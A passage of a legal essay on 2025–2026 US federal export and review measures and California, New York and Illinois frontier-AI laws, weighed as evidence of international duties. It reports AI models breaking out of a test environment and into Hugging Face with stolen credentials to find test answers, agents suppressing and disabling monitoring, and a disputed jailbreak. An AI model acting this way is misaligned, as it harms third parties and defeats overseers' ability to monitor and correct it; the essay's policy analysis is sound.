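Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The federal duty to report had lasted less than a year, counting from the January 2024 survey.

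The reasons were economic and political. During his campaign, Trump had promised to repeal what he called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A further order in January 2025 set out a policy of reducing regulatory burdens. In June 2026, Trump wrote that his administration had slashed the "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. It is relevant to *opinio juris* that none of these statements treats the reporting duty as required by international law.

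The administration then turned to the states, some of which had passed their own AI laws. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach. The December order treated the regulation itself as the problem, rather than any danger from the models. Its legal force was limited because a president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's statute by executive order.

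### Voluntary access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the administration reconsidered its position. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled a draft executive order on 21 May, reportedly because Trump feared it would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models. The draft would have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The final version, which Trump signed on 2 June, reduced this to 30 days.

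The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains no compute threshold and no duty to report training. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

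Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. The order focuses on cyberattacks and does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, both prominent in Biden's order. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The framework remained secret. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) noted in July that the administration stressed that the framework was voluntary but had not released its standards or procedures. Officials reportedly completed it in early August, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would see the details. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*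 (2026) announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. The secrecy affects the framework's value as state practice because other governments know that a review process exists but not what it requires.

### The export-control action of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), three days earlier.

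Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the instrument was a private "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the ban as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. American citizens could in theory keep using the models, but Anthropic could not quickly sort millions of users by nationality, and some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign. It withdrew both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counted 18 days in June without them.

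RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the government said it acted out of concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. The government and Anthropic also disagreed over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traced the action to a jailbreak report from Amazon. Others blamed Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Because the cause is disputed, it is hard to say how dangerous officials thought the models were.

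An article in the national security law publication Lawfare acknowledged that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed, and that export controls could be justified. But it said the controls were unlikely to work for long, because the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed during three years of chip controls.

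The legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that these rules fit chatbot access awkwardly. A model's outputs do not exist until someone requests them, and the Bureau itself has said that potential access is not a release. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights on the export control list, which Commerce could have used instead, but the Trump administration had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

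Anthropic complied anyway. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, attributes this to the criminal penalties behind the directive. Those penalties applied to giving foreign nationals access. The letter did not ban training, and under the reported restriction Anthropic could still have built a more powerful model as long as it gave no foreign nationals access to it.

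### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6. It announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, the model would go first to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government about their participation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad release.

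OpenAI did not mention any statute or formal order, or identify a particular danger, in its announcement as the Center for American Progress quotes it. The government's only visible power was the request itself, which came while Anthropic's models were still offline.

### Whether the United States now licenses models

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that these steps amount to licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had argued in August that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together they gave the president control over the standards a model must meet, which companies see it early and when it is released to the public. He also argued that the action against Anthropic gave every other developer reason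 to treat a government request as an order, and cited OpenAI's wait for approval as the example.

Some people on the political right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explained how this could happen without further threats. The test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which gives developers a commercial advantage if they take part. The same newsletter says the framework might instead become irrelevant.

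The order's text disclaims licensing, and the Congressional Research Service also reads it as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed permits without a statute to support them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. In the same journal, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) says the framework could work but criticises it for not binding developers that refuse to take part.

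These replies are convincing about the order but less so about what followed. Olaizola Rosenblat wrote on 5 June, a week before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order did not prevent the letter, because it limits only that section and the letter relied on export law. Even if courts would reject a permit system, that does not help a company that decides it cannot afford to fight the government while its product is offline.

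A better objection is that a licensing system needs a general requirement, and nobody has shown that one exists. The evidence covers two companies in a single month. Commerce acted against Anthropic after the release and without published criteria, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the department's letter "standardless". The arbitrariness that critics cite as proof of a bad licensing system is also a reason to doubt that a system exists. The known federal measures do not require anyone to obtain the permission described in article 6 of the Prevention Articles before training a model.

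"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government controlled the release of GPT-5.6, and perhaps of how it will treat other models with strong hacking abilities. The term is wrong for federal rules on training runs, because there has been no general federal duty even to report one since January 2025. A lawyer who cites the United States as a state that licenses this activity would also have to explain why its government formally denies doing so, and this contradiction reduces the weight of its practice.

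Some of the critics would accept a real licensing power. Rozenshtein notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. He also asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments would have to rely on Washington to tell them about a dangerous model, and neither Biden's order nor Trump's requires it to.

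## The laws of California, New York and Illinois

No general federal law requires developers to report training runs, and the main American rules on frontier AI come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties begin a year later. The three laws share most of their definitions, which California enacted first. They rely mainly on disclosure, and none requires developers to get official approval for a model. Earlier bills in California and New York would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

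### The bill that California rejected

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It aimed to prevent the catastrophic harms that many experts had warned of, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and ensure that it could fully shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly compliance checks by outside auditors.

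Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost even if nobody used them in high-risk settings. He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two bills. SB 53 dropped the duties that developers would have had before training and the ban on dangerous releases.

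### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications.

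By the common estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computation to meet the law's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but the revenue test also exempts small companies at the frontier from those duties. A start-up with revenue of $100 million could train a model with ten times the threshold amount of computation without having to publish a safety framework. The legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic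 risks and need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

### Catastrophic risk and the legislature's reasons

The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. "Work" here covers developing, storing, using and deploying a frontier model. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

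- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the threshold applies to each incident, two unrelated accidents that each killed 30 people would not meet it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

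This definition is closer to the Prevention Articles than the EU's definition of systemic risk is, because it requires a foreseeable risk of death, injury or property loss and does not depend on commercial reach. It still does not match the Articles' physical criterion. "Property" includes intangible property, so a purely financial theft could qualify, and harm in the weapons category depends on a person going on to make or release the weapon.

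In the findings at the start of the act, the legislature expressed concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through malicious use and malfunction, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Developers would have to use "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" to avoid these risks. The legislature also found that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public, so it made reporting compulsory.

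The findings also praise California's lead in AI and the benefits it may bring to Californians, including in medicine and wildfire prevention. They do not mention a duty to other countries. They describe the act's purpose as transparency and add that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This wording resembles the international standard of due diligence, but it refers to care by companies.

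### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the possibility that a model evades oversight. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

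A developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. For example, if it has committed in the framework not to release a model above a certain danger level, releasing one is a violation. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum for what developers must commit to.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies can include this information in the "system cards" that many already publish with their models.

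Companies use some models heavily before releasing them. California's SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state that they are planning or have begun a training run, so the Office may first learn of a model from one of these summaries.

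Developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
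- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three require actual harm. If foreign spies copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under this list to report the theft. The act's separate protections for employees who report dangers use a broader definition, which also covers weight theft that damages property.

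The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% or more. The state act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, though they also must report incidents and publish basic information.

Earlier drafts of the California law were stricter, and a July 2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final changes, listed in a later California Legislature analysis, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes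 the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its latest model release, which OpenAI denied.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious test. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

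Pho reported in September that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This fits the statutory list, since the models attacked another company's servers and no deaths or injuries were reported. The law's findings name AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers that justified it, yet an actual hack by a frontier developer's own models did not trigger the duty to report. Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

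California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also relies on its law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Both legal grounds are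 much older than SB 53, and neither depends on the AI statute's narrow list of incidents.

The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

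Another of Bonta's points is closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Under the statute, OpenAI would have had to report this if the agents used deception and their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both conditions are matters of judgment, and the developer makes the first assessment.

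### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced almost all of the act's text with provisions modelled on California's law.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as passed in June, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The act also required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. The state could have sought a court order, as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and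 $30 million for later ones.

This ban covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, but exempted training, development and evaluation. Even the stricter New York text would therefore have let a developer carry out a dangerous training run, as long as it did not then use or release the model.

The June version also had different criteria for which models it covered. Besides 10²⁶ operations, it required a computing cost of more than $100 million, and it had no revenue test. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended law has no separate rule for distilled models.

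The June text would also have held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended law adopts California's simpler test of whether the developer's work "materially contributes" to the harm.

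The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. As in California, a company may violate the law by releasing a model against its own framework, but the state does not set a level of risk at which release becomes illegal. The final version also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

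From 1 January 2027, the law prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It does not have to describe any model, training run or safety measure. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it does not have one.

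This formally makes filing a condition of training a model in New York, but officials do not assess the model or decide whether work may go ahead. The requirement is therefore registration in practice and falls short of authorization under article 6 of the Prevention Articles.

The statements and incident reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, such as asking developers to send it their safety frameworks. It must publish a list of registered developers. California's law does not give the Office of Emergency Services a comparable general power to write rules.

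New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. But the amendment narrowed what they must report. The June text covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would have had a good chance of meeting that test, but the final law uses California's four categories and could easily fail to cover it.

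### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. It sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An audit can show that a company has ignored its own safety plan,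 which California and New York do not routinely check, but it does not decide whether the plan is good enough or the model safe to release. The bill passed with broad support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

### The three laws compared

The compute and revenue thresholds are the same in all three states, as is the definition of catastrophic risk.

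| Law | Trigger | Duty | Recipient of reports | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
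| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also receives incident reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

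For a developer that operates in all three states, the shortest deadline will matter most. If it learned of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, it would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to California by 16 March.

The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. California and Illinois may pass them to their legislature, their governor, the federal government or state agencies, while New York may send them to "other governmental entities".

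Each law also allows a federal incident-reporting standard to replace the state's own if it is at least equivalent. Illinois would require the federal standard to include independent audits as well. The 2026 federal framework is a poor candidate because it is voluntary and largely secret.

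## The view that the rules treat large training runs as hazardous activities

Governments usually require the operator of a dam or chemical plant to identify itself, assess what could go wrong and report accidents. Several now have similar requirements for frontier AI. A lawyer could therefore argue that these governments already treat large training runs as hazardous activities in the sense of the Prevention Articles, whatever their statutes call them.

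No published work appears to argue directly from frontier AI laws to a rule of customary law, so this view is a reconstruction. Writers on cross-border AI harm have mostly proposed new rules. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, wants a narrow binding agreement on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover only systems above a compute-and-capability threshold, just as the international standards adopted after 2008 covered only banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. Maroz (2026), in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior*, holds that existing international law fully applies to AI, but considers a treaty premature and proposes voluntary principles. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on compensation schemes, such as those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents.

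### Comparison with the Prevention Articles

| Duty of the state of origin | Closest rule on frontier AI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: pass legislation and set up monitoring | The AI Office's supervision in the EU; reporting laws in the American states | Close in the EU, partial in the United States |
| Article 6: require permission before the activity starts | New York's disclosure statement, which officials do not assess | None |
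| Article 7: base that decision on an assessment of harm abroad | Developers' own risk assessments | Partial |
| Article 8: notify other states at risk before deciding | No equivalent | None |
| Article 13: inform the public likely to be affected | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports | Partial |
| Article 16: prepare contingency plans | Incident reports to emergency agencies in California and Illinois | Partial at most |
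| Article 17: warn other states of an emergency | Incident reports to the developer's own regulator | None between governments |

The rules match article 5 most closely. The International Law Commission mentioned monitoring in that article to highlight the inspections that states generally carry out on hazardous activities. The European Commission has a similar power, since it can demand information and evaluate models. The American state laws rely more on what developers report, although from 2028 auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents. The International Law Commission also expected operators to bear the costs of prevention and the state to pay for its own administration. New York goes further by making developers pay the regulator's costs as well.

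Frontier AI rules also partly match article 6. According to the International Law Commission, the duty to require permission also obliges a state to find out whether risky activities are taking place on its territory. The EU's notification duty serves that purpose, as Biden's reporting duty did. Article 6 also covers major changes to an activity, which can include expansion past an allowed threshold. The EU's cumulative count of compute is similar, since later fine-tuning can bring a model under the EU's rules. But article 6 mainly requires a public authority to authorize the activity, and no frontier AI law requires authorization before training.

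Article 7 has only a partial counterpart because no official decision depends on the developers' assessments. Its history, however, is the best precedent for this view. Environmental impact assessment began as a domestic legal requirement in the United States in the 1970s. Canada and Europe followed, and a European directive of 1985 set a minimum standard for member states. By the time the International Law Commission finished the Articles, about 70 developing countries had some legislation on it. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that general international law now required an assessment where a proposed industrial activity might cause significant harm across a border.

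Domestic statutes can therefore start an international rule even if legislators did not have one in mind. For impact assessment, though, states had also made commitments to one another. They had adopted a convention on assessment across borders, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 called for both assessment and notice to other states. No comparable commitments accompany the AI laws.

The published safety frameworks partly match article 13, and anyone abroad can read them online. But the International Law Commission also had public participation in mind, including meetings and hearings, and none of the AI laws provides for a hearing on a planned training run.

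Incident reports are not a close match for article 17. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the EU's reports are meant to help manage systemic risk and to reduce the gap between what frontier companies know and what the government knows. Article 17 addresses the gap between a government that knows of an emergency and other governments that don't. This gap is smaller within the EU because the AI Office belongs to an institution that serves all 27 members. Outside the EU, nothing in these laws resembles the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to tell other countries the time, place and nature of an accident, its likely cause and the protective measures taken.

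### The inference from scale, danger and burden

Similar procedures do not prove that lawmakers saw a similar hazard. Banks also file reports and undergo inspections, but the Prevention Articles do not cover banking. Supporters of the view must therefore also draw on which activity lawmakers chose to regulate, what danger they named and which companies they imposed duties on to infer that they saw such a hazard.

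These laws select models by the amount of computation used to train them, whereas most AI regulation concerns how people use a system. The International Law Commission thought that activities with a risk of cross-border harm have some identifiable general characteristics, such as their energy source, a location near a border or the use of listed dangerous substances. It also named the size of an operation as a factor in deciding how much care a state must take. A compute threshold could similarly be a measurable sign that a training run needs scrutiny before anyone knows whether it is dangerous.

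The class was also small when lawmakers defined it. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the EU's rules will depend in practice on a small group of potential leading models that the authorities already know. It also warns that many more companies will probably produce frontier models if progress stops depending on ever larger pre-training runs. Compute would then be a poorer sign of danger, and the comparison with a listed hazardous substance would be harder to defend.

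The danger that lawmakers named fits the Prevention Articles better than the threshold does. California's law targets mass harm, as Wharton's *SB 53* notes, while Biden's order and the EU's Code of Practice both mention loss of control. Rare but grave dangers like these are typical of the activities that the International Law Commission called ultrahazardous. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which Maroz quotes, the International Court of Justice confirmed that both the probability and the severity of harm matter. The AI laws give much less information about probability than about severity, beyond California's requirement that a catastrophic risk be foreseeable and material.

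How officials apply a law can matter more than its text, as the United Nations commentary on the 2018 Conclusions notes. California concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, although AI-enabled hacking was one of the dangers that motivated the law. That conclusion weakens the claim that California treats frontier AI like a chemical plant.

### Whether the rules go against a state's interests

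The last part of the inference relies on the 2018 Conclusions, which give more weight to practice that runs against a state's clear interests. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, many of them in California. Governments rarely hamper their most valuable industry without a reason, so one could infer that those that adopted these rules felt obliged to do so.

However, the rules place only a small burden on companies. The Commerce Department estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. California's maximum penalty is small for the companies that face it, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

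CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills did not succeed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047 and New York's original ban on dangerous releases fit that pattern. If lawmakers had believed that international law required them to act, one would expect at least some of them to have accepted a heavy burden, but the record suggests that they regulated where the burden was light.

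California is also not a state in international law, and the national government was moving in the opposite direction. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's briefing, contrasts SB 53 with the Trump administration's light approach and notes that Congress had tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as filling a gap that Congress had left. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other US states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is a domestic aim that may serve California's interests.

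This test is no easier for the EU to pass, because many of the companies its rules burden are American. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold out of concern for their own firms.

The only clearly costly measure was the export-control action against Anthropic in June 2026. But the US government justified it on national security grounds, so it was acting in its own interest. Even a costly measure would not prove acceptance as law, only make it more likely.

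### Duties derived from precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) makes a more developed argument for an international duty to regulate AI, one that does not depend on these laws. It argues that states must act against the risk of human extinction from AI even though nobody can say how large that risk is. The argument starts from the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

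Lawyers disagree about whether the principle applies beyond the environment. To support broader application, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, trade rules on food safety and European court decisions on public health. They acknowledge contrary authority, including a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that the principle's status in general international law was still unsettled.

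A further difficulty is whether precaution obliges states to act or only justifies action. The argument here relies on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which the specialist chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence and applied it wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This is probably the most useful step in the argument, because it links precaution to a duty that states already accept.

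Critics reply that AI's benefits are concrete while the danger is speculative. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety against potentially catastrophic risks when nobody can assign them a probability.

Druzin and colleagues also invoke the right to life, which binds states under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and, they argue, under customary law. States must protect people from threats that companies create, although the right does not bind companies directly. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, requires due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats, even if they are not imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, it considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights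 has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. It expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

This approach avoids the physical criterion in the Prevention Articles, since the duty to protect life does not depend on what creates the threat. But the decisions it relies on concerned a waste site, a reservoir and a rising sea, hazards whose workings scientists can already describe. Extending them to human extinction by AI, a risk with no agreed mechanism or probability, is a bigger step than Druzin and colleagues acknowledge.

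They treat national AI laws as evidence of a gap. In their account, Biden's order dealt with fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and the labour market, and the EU AI Act does not directly confront extinction. They regard the vetoed SB 1047 as an attempt to address existential risk. Their description of Biden's order omits its requirement for reports on models that could evade human control through deception. They also wrote before California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act, both of which now cover loss of control. Still, if the laws fail to address the risk, they are poor evidence that states already accept a customary duty to address it.

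A related argument from 2023 applies the right to life to the United States alone. The country ratified the Covenant in 1992. The Human Rights Committee holds that a state's duty to protect life covers the activities of companies based there and extends to people abroad if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. In 2023 the White House acknowledged in a research plan an "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. On this argument, the government could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, and it could breach the Covenant if it failed to license and supervise the companies pursuing such systems.

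The United States disputes the Committee's position on people abroad and on private companies. Enforcement would also be weak, because only another state could bring a complaint against the United States and the Committee can only make recommendations. The argument still shows how an official document can matter without any sign of *opinio juris*, since the White House plan serves only to prove what the government knew.

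### Support for claims (a) and (b)

The AI laws can similarly support claim (b), which needs no new custom. A legislature's finding that frontier AI could kill many people in one incident is relevant to the threshold in article 2, because it is evidence that the possible harm is severe and that a government could foresee it.

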